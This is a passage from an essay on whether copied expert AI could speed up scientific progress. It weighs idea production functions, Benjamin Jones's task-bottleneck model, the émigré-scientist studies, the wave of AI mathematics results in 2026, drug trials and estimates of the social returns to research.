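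There is also reason to think λ would be different for AI. As research expanded over the past century, universities and companies presumably hired the most able people first, so the average ability of researchers fell. This decline would look like duplication in the data. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to it. Copies of a model are all equally able, so λ could be closer to 1 for AI, unless copies that think alike duplicate each other's work more than people do.

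Early evidence on scientists who use AI is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 percent. Crowding would produce this pattern, although early adopters may have been more prolific anyway. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite tendency. After the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of many proteins, basic research grew faster on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those already mapped.

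### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse used the formula to ask how much AI would have to contribute for the world to make a century of progress in ten years. Growth of 1.25 percent a year multiplies the level of technology by about three and a half over a century. They estimate that fitting this into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold. That figure assumes a large jump at the start. If the growth were smooth, effort would have to roughly double every year, increasing a thousandfold or more over the decade.

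They then estimated how quickly AI research effort could grow once AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer train models with more computing power, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms still make models 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run them doubles each year. Together, these multiply research effort by five each year. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold each year, roughly the rate they estimated for AI research effort in 2025.

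These are annual rates, so effort that grows fivefold a year for ten years grows by a factor of about ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in the decade. (Solving the formula in continuous time gives about 280, which doesn't affect the argument.) A reader who mistook the fivefold increase for the total over the decade would get only about 15 years' worth of progress from the same formula, which few people would call an explosion.

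The main weakness is how far the formula is extrapolated. Economists fitted it to a period in which research effort rose about twentyfold, and the conservative scenario applies it to a ten-million-fold rise. Formulas that give similar results over the first range can give very different ones over the second. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one such alternative, which they credit to Phil Trammell. It assumes that researchers first divide up the work they can do in parallel, so each later recruit has less to do. Growth then rises with the logarithm of effort. For small changes from today's level of effort, this formula matches the original with λ at 0.75. But if effort rises ten-million-fold while technology stays fixed, the original formula multiplies growth by about 178,000 and the logarithmic one by about 13.

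Even a 13-fold speedup would be more than enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, but this calculation leaves out rising difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find. If β is set back to 2.4 and effort still grows fivefold every year, the logarithmic formula gives a little under 40 years of progress in the decade.

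The choice of formula changes the answer from about 300 years to about 40, and historical data can't show which formula is right, because nobody has ever seen research effort grow like that. Progress at four times the usual pace would be faster than anything in the modern record, but well short of the tenfold speedup Amodei forecast for biology.

### Two mass arrivals

The formula treats researchers as an input and leaves out the institutions that have to employ them and publish their work. Two groups of émigré scientists show how much those institutions matter.

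After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians left, and many settled in the United States. The Soviet state had restricted travel and correspondence for decades, so mathematicians on the two sides had specialized in different subjects. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) used this as a natural experiment, comparing Americans in subjects where the Soviets were strong, who faced many new competitors, with Americans in other subjects, who faced few. The first group's output fell relative to the second's. Its members became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing altogether, and less likely to write a high-impact paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

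The chemists who fled Nazi Germany had a very different effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Because émigrés may have moved into fields that were already growing quickly in America, Moser and her coauthors also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have known they would have to leave, and still found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the field, and those already working in it did not become more productive.

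The results probably differ because chemistry had more room for newcomers than mathematics did. American universities in the 1990s had a limited number of mathematics posts, and journals had a limited number of pages, so a Soviet mathematician who got a post or published a paper usually kept an American out. American chemistry was expanding in the middle of the century. Companies could hire more chemists if their work was profitable, and the patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants. But the two studies also use different measures, one counting papers and the other patents. The German chemists may also have brought skills that Americans lacked, whereas the Soviet mathematicians competed most with Americans who already worked on the same subjects.

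MacAskill and Moorhouse cite both studies as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research. The émigré chemists support this, but the Soviet mathematicians are closer to a counterexample, at least for published papers. But if journals print a fixed number of pages, the number of papers cannot rise much even when mathematicians prove more good theorems, so the Soviet result may reflect a shortage of pages more than of ideas.

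Neither episode provides a worldwide estimate of λ, because the émigrés were already doing research before they moved. Copied expert AI would add to the world's total research effort. The first large addition of this kind came in 2026, also in mathematics.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians easily absorbed the year's first famous result, as a research community normally does with a good new idea. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

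On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discussed some of those in his own field, theoretical computer science. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is infeasible in general to improve even slightly on the standard approximate answers. Another result showed that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. Several results answered questions that Aaronson had worked on or posed, including one that had been a favorite of his since 1998. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls that as recently as January he expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years.

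A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its central construction was unlike anything in the field. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state precisely what one key component achieved, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. She also thought people had a lot to learn from the paper.

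Many of the results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians can therefore trust a proof before they understand it. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, and Gasarch expects people to need time to do that, read the proofs and write clear accounts of them. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

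Duplicated effort also appeared quickly. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the much harder problem of P versus NP. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger bound (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A second proof can be worth having, but both companies had used computing power on the same problem when thousands of others were available. Famous problems attract many researchers at once, whether human or AI, which is one reason to expect λ to stay below 1.

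A long list of solved problems can also exaggerate how much technology has advanced. One of the October results is a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers, which breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The old method takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of digits. The new one replaces log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. This is a theoretical breakthrough, but the saving is far less than one part in a million for any number that could fit in a computer, so it would add almost nothing to A in the idea production function.

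### Who reads the papers

The added effort soon led to more submissions at conferences, which have limited room for papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee adopted new rules, including a limit of five submissions per author, but the public list still reached 1,665 submissions. Submissions also rose 50 percent from the previous year at SODA, which covers algorithms, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

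Some of this growth may not be due to AI. ICLR submissions had already grown from 12,000 to 20,000 the year before. But STOC's committee says people can now use AI to generate a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, and it is trying to address this. If each submission went to just one of the committee's 99 members, each member would have about 17 papers, compared with 8 at the old volume, and a serious review needs more than one reader per paper.

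The committee responded by asking authors to show that they understand their own work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and all listed authors must be human. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching all the videos would take between 555 and 830 hours. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it, so machine-made proofs are still allowed, but the committee wants somebody at the conference who can answer questions about them.

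Hiring committees have a similar problem, because they used to treat proving a hard theorem as evidence of ability. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, says they can no longer rely on publication counts, because candidates can produce more papers with AI, or on recommendation letters, many of which now seem to be written by AI. He considers disclosures of AI use unreliable too, because candidates will word them carefully once committees start to judge people by them. He relays a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three works per candidate from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether candidates understand them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly recommend talks, discussion and oral examination. Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, wanted employers and journals to announce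 immediately what kinds of work they would reward, so that young mathematicians would know what to spend their time on (*Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*).

Some of this trouble predates AI. Fortnow points out that computer scientists had long been publishing too many small papers because employers counted them, and asks why it took AI for the field to put quality first. Still, the parallel with the Soviet mathematicians is close. STOC lasts five days however many people submit, and universities have not created new posts to match the new theorems, so authors compete harder for the same places as the supply of proofs rises. The AI systems of 2026 don't need salaries or posts, but they make it much harder for a young mathematician to earn a post by proving theorems.

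### Whether understanding is now the scarce input

Many mathematicians have concluded that their field no longer lacks proofs. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Mathematicians built their journals, careers and prizes on the assumption that solving a hard problem was rare. Tao argues that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable long-term goals, and that pursuing it blindly has become harmful. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) go further and name imagination as the main bottleneck. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks that deciding which questions matter will become a central part of a mathematician's work, since most theorems have no direct practical use and get their importance from the people who care about them.

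There is something to this, but Tao adds that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after people have used enormous amounts of computing power on them. For those problems, proofs are as scarce as ever. The abundance so far is in other parts of mathematics, where AI has solved many problems that people thought were hard, and human readers cannot keep up with the output.

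The shortage of human attention is severe because there are few qualified readers and new specialists take years to train. Braverman puts the academic research community in American mathematics at about 8,000 people. Only a few of them could read any particular paper. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, warns his colleagues that they will all now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, as many of their students already have. Meanwhile, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and far more people could release hundreds of manuscripts at once.

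But AI can help with reading as well as with proving. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer account of the Unique Games proof and got one, which led Gasarch to wonder why OpenAI had not done the same before publishing. If models become good explainers, people will understand more in each hour they spend reading. That may not be enough, because they still have to think through even a clear explanation at human speed.

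How much this slows progress depends on the goal. If the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it, as Tao and many of his colleagues believe, then human attention directly limits the field's output, and a thousand more proofs will add little until somebody has absorbed them. In technology, which the idea production function describes, nobody needs to understand a result to use it. A programmer can install a faster algorithm without reading the proof that it works, and an AI instance can build on another instance's theorem before any human has read it. The human backlog would then not slow research much, but people would understand less and less of the technology they used.

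Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case for adding researchers. Tao attributes AI's success there partly to the fact that computers can check proofs and the work needs no experiments. Ten thousand more instances can start on ten thousand more conjectures the same afternoon, without new laboratories.

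## Where more intelligence stops speeding research up

Most research outside mathematics needs more than thought. A biologist needs cells, a particle physicist needs an accelerator, and a company with a new drug needs patients to test it on. Economists call the gain from one extra unit of an input, with the other inputs unchanged, its marginal return. Amodei applies this idea to AI, using "marginal return to intelligence" to mean how much faster a task goes when whoever does it is smarter. He draws a comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring another adds very little.

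Duplicated work and harder problems give premise 2 some support, but if they were the only obstacles, enough extra researchers could still speed progress up to any rate, at least for a while. A shortage of planes is more serious because it can set a limit that adding pilots won't raise.

### Five limits and some ways around them

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world. Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of a treatment's long-term effects on people can take decades. Many experiments also have to wait for earlier results. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

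Complexity is another limit. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the first measurement grow so quickly that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people with computers can now. Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments, have also held back technologies that worked. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

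He expects all of these limits except physical law to hold intelligence back severely at first and less so later, as AI finds ways around them. Biologists might learn to do in a dish what they now do in live animals, and better science might make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary.

Research would still involve some waiting. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years' worth happening in one. A line of research that needs eight six-month experiments in a row will take four years whether one team or a million AI instances work on it, but the million instances could pursue thousands of other lines in that time.

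One commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much, and asks how anybody could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be, but Amodei's forecast covers only 5 to 10 years, so a limit that AI removes in year 15 would still hold for the whole period.

### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to measure how much these limits matter. He treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analyzing the results. Three quantities determine how much AI can speed it up:

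- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
- M is how good the machines are, on average, at those tasks.
- θ (theta) is how strongly the tasks depend on each other.

Progress on a project is an average of performance on its separate tasks, and θ determines the kind of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. The lower θ is, the more the worst tasks count. Jones assumes that θ is below 0, so a project that fails completely at any one task makes no progress.

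When θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean, which is the correct average for speeds over equal distances. If a driver covers the first half of a trip at 60 miles an hour and the second half at 20, his average speed is 30. If he could cover the first half instantly, his average would rise only to 40.

Jones's Proposition 1 gives the rate of progress for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people as well as possible. It is proportional to

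1 / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1−γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Here μ is the cost of a machine, w is a researcher's wage, and H is a person's productivity. So a unit of work costs μ/M when a machine does it and w/H when a person does it. When θ is negative, b is positive.

To find the ceiling, suppose that machines start at cost parity, so that μ/M equals w/H. The shares γ and 1−γ add up to 1, so the expression in square brackets is just (w/H)^b. Now let M rise without limit. The cost of machine work falls to zero, the first term disappears, and (1−γ)(w/H)^b remains. Dividing the new rate of progress by the old one cancels w/H and gives

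greatest possible speed-up = (1−γ)^(−1/b) = (1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ)

When θ is −1, the exponent is −2. Infinitely good machines then make research 4 times as fast if they do half the tasks, and 100 times as fast if they do 90 percent.

The factor of 4 comes from two doublings. Half the work now takes no time, which makes the project twice as fast. That half also costs nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, which then goes twice as fast too. The second doubling requires that money can speed up the remaining work. Hiring more technicians may do that for some tasks, but it won't make mice age faster. If extra spending can't speed up the remaining tasks, the project goes only twice as fast overall.

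| Share of tasks machines do | Ceiling if money speeds up the rest | Ceiling if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Once machines are very good at most research tasks, the few tasks they don't do limit the speed of research most. Suppose machines do 90 percent of the tasks and are 10,000 times as good at them as at the start. Research is then 84 times as fast, according to Jones's formula. Making the same machines a million times as good raises this only to 98 times. But if machines did 95 percent of the tasks and were 10,000 times as good at them, research would be about 280 times as fast.

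Real laboratories are not at cost parity, because they bought machines that do some tasks better than people and so already have part of the gain. Their ceiling in Jones's model depends on the share of their budget spent on machines, which is at most γ. In the United States, about a third of research spending is not on labor. If everything bought with that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of it pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI could take over only half of that third, with infinite productivity, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

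Those two figures assume that people keep all the tasks they have now. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of people's tasks, the ceiling would be 4, and if it took over 90 percent, the ceiling would be 225. These are all initial speed-ups, which shrink later if ideas get harder to find.

### Whether biology could go ten times as fast

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology, and Jones calculated what that would require. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, and if it took over only that many, it would have to be infinitely good at them. If it took over more than 80 percent, machines would need to be only about ten times as good as today's. Jones concludes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer.

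Amodei might well agree with the arithmetic, though in Jones's terms he expects γ to be high. He describes a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and running them through robots or human assistants, and says people often mistake this for a tool for analyzing data. But a technician following an AI's instructions still works at human speed, so γ will stay well below 1 until robots can do most laboratory work.

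Amodei and Jones both use AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, as an example. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle because it did much better than decades of careful physical modeling by people. Jones points out that it has not sped up drug design very much, since predicting a protein's shape is only one of many steps. Both are right, but the example supports Amodei's forecast only if AI can make similar gains in most of the other steps.

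The ceilings also depend heavily on θ. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is 1,000 if θ is −0.5, 100 if θ is −1, and only about 32 if θ is −2. Jones takes his value from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below 0 in all of them, with a typical value of about −1. However, their estimates come from changes in the people on a team, and a team with a much better machine might behave differently.

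Computers provide a cruder test. Benjamin Jones notes that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they used to. Charles Jones, another economist, observes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is good evidence against the ordinary average, but it can't show whether θ is −0.5 or −2.

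Economists call a task that holds everything else back a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal. Charles Jones adds that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI even while they slow the benefits. A financial system works only if every part does, so a hacker may need to break only one part to stop it working.

Weak links can also limit the benefits of successful research. Someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease or dementia, so ten times as much progress against cancer would not bring ten times the gain in life expectancy. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. But he also points out that a small speed-up would matter a great deal over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people today.

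### A proof and a drug

A mathematical proof needs little except thought. Jones says superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, and the results of autumn 2026 fit that well. He says progress in drug development might speed up only modestly.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and the molecule that would act on it. Insilico says this took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Years of tests followed, first in the laboratory and then in people. In September 2026 Insilico announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The company calls the trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to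 take another three to four years if things go well.

On that schedule, rentosertib will have taken 10 to 11 years from the start of the search to approval. If AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, the total would have been about a seventh shorter.

Lungs scar slowly, so researchers usually follow each patient in such a trial for about a year, and more intelligence won't shorten that year. AI might still save time on recruiting patients, choosing doses and preparing documents. It might also design better drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell whether a drug does anything. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in about two.

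The vaccines had advantages that a lung drug doesn't. So many people were catching COVID that researchers could see within months whether vaccinated volunteers fell ill less often. For slow diseases, the best hope for faster trials may be a biomarker, an early sign in the body that reliably predicts what will happen later. Amodei considers biomarkers especially important for drugs against aging, which would otherwise take decades to test. But researchers can't trust a new biomarker until they have compared it with what eventually happens to patients, so its first use may save no time unless old samples and records can provide that comparison.

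Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies finding that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and at companies whose experts know the field well enough to throw out false leads. So human expertise can also be an input that AI needs.

### The conditions geniuses worked under

The great scientists of the past had more insight than their colleagues but worked under the same physical limits. Jennifer Doudna's bacteria grew no faster than anyone else's, and a Nobel laureate's drug needs as long a trial as any other. History can therefore show how much extra intellect helps when few people have it and laboratories are short of good ideas to test, but not how much it helps when it is plentiful and every laboratory has a backlog of ideas to test.

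Waldinger found that dismissals of scientists hurt German departments more than bombing did. Good scientists were the scarce input at the time. If each department had a million copies of its best scientist, losing a laboratory would probably hurt more.

Jones's model shows how quickly the value of extra intelligence can fall. Suppose machines do half the tasks, start at cost parity, and θ is −1. At first, making the machines 1 percent better speeds up research by 0.5 percent. Once they are 100 times as good, another 1 percent speeds it up by only about 0.09 percent. We need the second figure to forecast the effects of copied expert AI, but comparing a genius with ordinary colleagues measures something like the first.

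This weakens Amodei's argument from repeat discoverers but doesn't refute it. He may well be right that ingenuity was the limit in biology in the past. He also guesses that hundreds of major discoveries could be made by someone clever enough to connect existing facts, and that many of them, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. If so, a million instances could make them at the same time, and biology would advance very quickly for a while. After that, most of the remaining discoveries would need new data, and intelligence would help much less.

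The historical record could understate how useful intelligence will be, because a genius could not also do everybody else's job. Copies of an AI could also write the software, order the materials and analyze the data, which would raise γ as well as M.

### Whether AI research has the same limits

AI research happens entirely on computers, so it might seem as free of these limits as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of what could happen once AI can do all of AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. If each round added more research capacity than the next one required, progress would keep accelerating without new chips, which people call a software intelligence explosion.

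But researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. This takes a lot of computing power, which limits AI research the way laboratories limit biology. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

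Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is θ on a different scale (a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can replace computing power. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power will eventually stop an explosion, unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

They got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace it. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

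The second way of counting makes more sense, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only one report on how OpenAI split its computing power in 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which may be why the estimate came out near zero. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong".

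The usual models count research effort in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, much like γ. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

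An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and no task gets more work than before.

Tadepalli then estimated how much each kind of progress gains from a doubling of all the research done so far. Efficiency rises about 2.1-fold, and it has to rise at least twofold for progress to keep accelerating. Capability easily exceeds its own threshold, since the same doubling makes the ceiling set by human tasks rise about 11-fold. But the inputs are so uncertain that an explosion occurs in only 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves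 out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu asked.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. They estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 and had only improved the machines for tasks already automated. This supports the view that how many tasks machines do matters more than how well they do them. The figure is rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge when machines took over each one. It falls to 57 percent if they assume that tasks depend on each other even more strongly.

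They then simulated the future with σ at 0.3, which makes weak links stronger than in Benjamin Jones's examples. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines start to improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means that growth accelerates until the model no longer applies. Even then, the explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links, and it never happens if people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks.

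*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic result. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years in the model, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

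The two groups agree that weak links matter and disagree mostly about how soon machines will take them over. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share of tasks that need people shrinks at first by 1.7 percent a year in the slow case and 4 percent in the fast one. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply that this share shrinks by more than 90 percent a year. The estimates come from tests in which the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

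Those tests cover only software and research tasks done on a computer, so they are a poor guide to how fast machines will take over the rest of the economy. But Jones and Tonetti's slow case is based on decades when machines took over work such as welding and spray-painting cars, and it is probably too slow for any work AI can do on a computer. In a laboratory that grows cells and recruits patients, the pace of research will depend on how quickly robots and new methods replace the physical work.

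## Why the contributions of exceptional people spread

Premise 3 is that most of the value of exceptional researchers' findings goes to other people, and a good deal of evidence supports it. To judge whether the same would be true of copied expert AI, we need to know why this happens. Economists usually start by distinguishing ideas from the people who have them.

### A design and a skill

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of economic growth on the difference between rival goods, which only one person can use at a time, and nonrival goods, which many people can use at once. Romer's example of a rival skill is the ability to add, which is lost when the person who has it dies and takes as much work to teach to a second person as to the first. A design for a new product is nonrival, and it can still be used after its designer dies. An exceptional researcher has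 limited time but can produce nonrival designs. Von Neumann could not work on computers during the hours he spent on bombs, but engineers could use his computer design during those hours.

Nonrivalry lets an idea spread, but its owner may still keep others from using it, and Romer's theory explains why nonrivalry itself gives the owner a reason to do so. Suppose a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a disk drive. To double its output it needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can use the same design. If competition then pushes the price down to the cost of making each drive, the company can pay its workers and lenders but never recovers what it spent on the design. A company that invents for profit therefore has to keep rivals from using its inventions for a while or lose money.

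### Who gained from past innovation

The best-known estimate of how much innovators gain from their innovations comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2004), who calculated that they keep about 2.2 percent of the total benefit. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, still cites this figure to show that consumers benefit most.

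Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When a new technology lowers a company's costs, the company can hold its price and take the gain as profit, or cut its price and pass the gain on to customers. He inferred from how profits moved with productivity that innovators keep about 7 percent of the gain at first, and judged that this share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. An innovator would keep a little over 2 percent after five years and less than 1 percent after ten.

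The 2.2 percent figure counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so it leaves out researchers' salaries and the ordinary profit a company needs to stay in business. It also counts all productivity growth as a benefit of innovation, including growth from university research that no company could have charged for. And because it is an average, it is a poor guide to what the most successful innovators keep. ITIF points out that only 13.8 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, so the revenue from each approved drug has to cover about six failures. The maker of a successful drug may keep far more than 2 percent of its value.

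Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the total benefit of research instead of the innovator's share. Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research tasks, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. The country saves a year's research spending, which is about 2.7 percent of its national income. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so people are 1.8 percent poorer in every future year than they would have been. If a benefit next year is worth 5 percent less than the same benefit today, that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of one year's income. The benefit per dollar of research is then

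(g / r) / (x / y) = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of income that goes to research. Each dollar brings $13.30 of benefit. Jones and Summers then checked how far less favorable assumptions would lower the figure.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Research pays off immediately | $13.30 |
| Research pays off after 10 years | $8.10 |
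| Research pays off after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs also include companies' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.30 |
| Costs also include all growth in capital per worker | $4.00 |

The discount rate matters just as much. At 10 percent the baseline falls to $6.70, and at 1 percent it rises to $66.70. The main weakness is that the baseline attributes all growth in income per person to research, though some growth comes from workers who get better at their jobs or have good ideas outside research. But the calculation also understates the benefits of research, because national income misses much of the value of better health and the calculation leaves out benefits to other countries.

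This method can't show who received the benefits, but a rough estimate is possible. If each dollar of research produced $13.30 in benefits and the people who paid for it only broke even, they kept 7.5 percent of the value. At $4.00 per dollar, they kept 25 percent. Both shares are well above Nordhaus's, partly because he excluded the normal return on investment. Companies hope to do better than break even, so the true share could be higher, but most of the value probably went to others.

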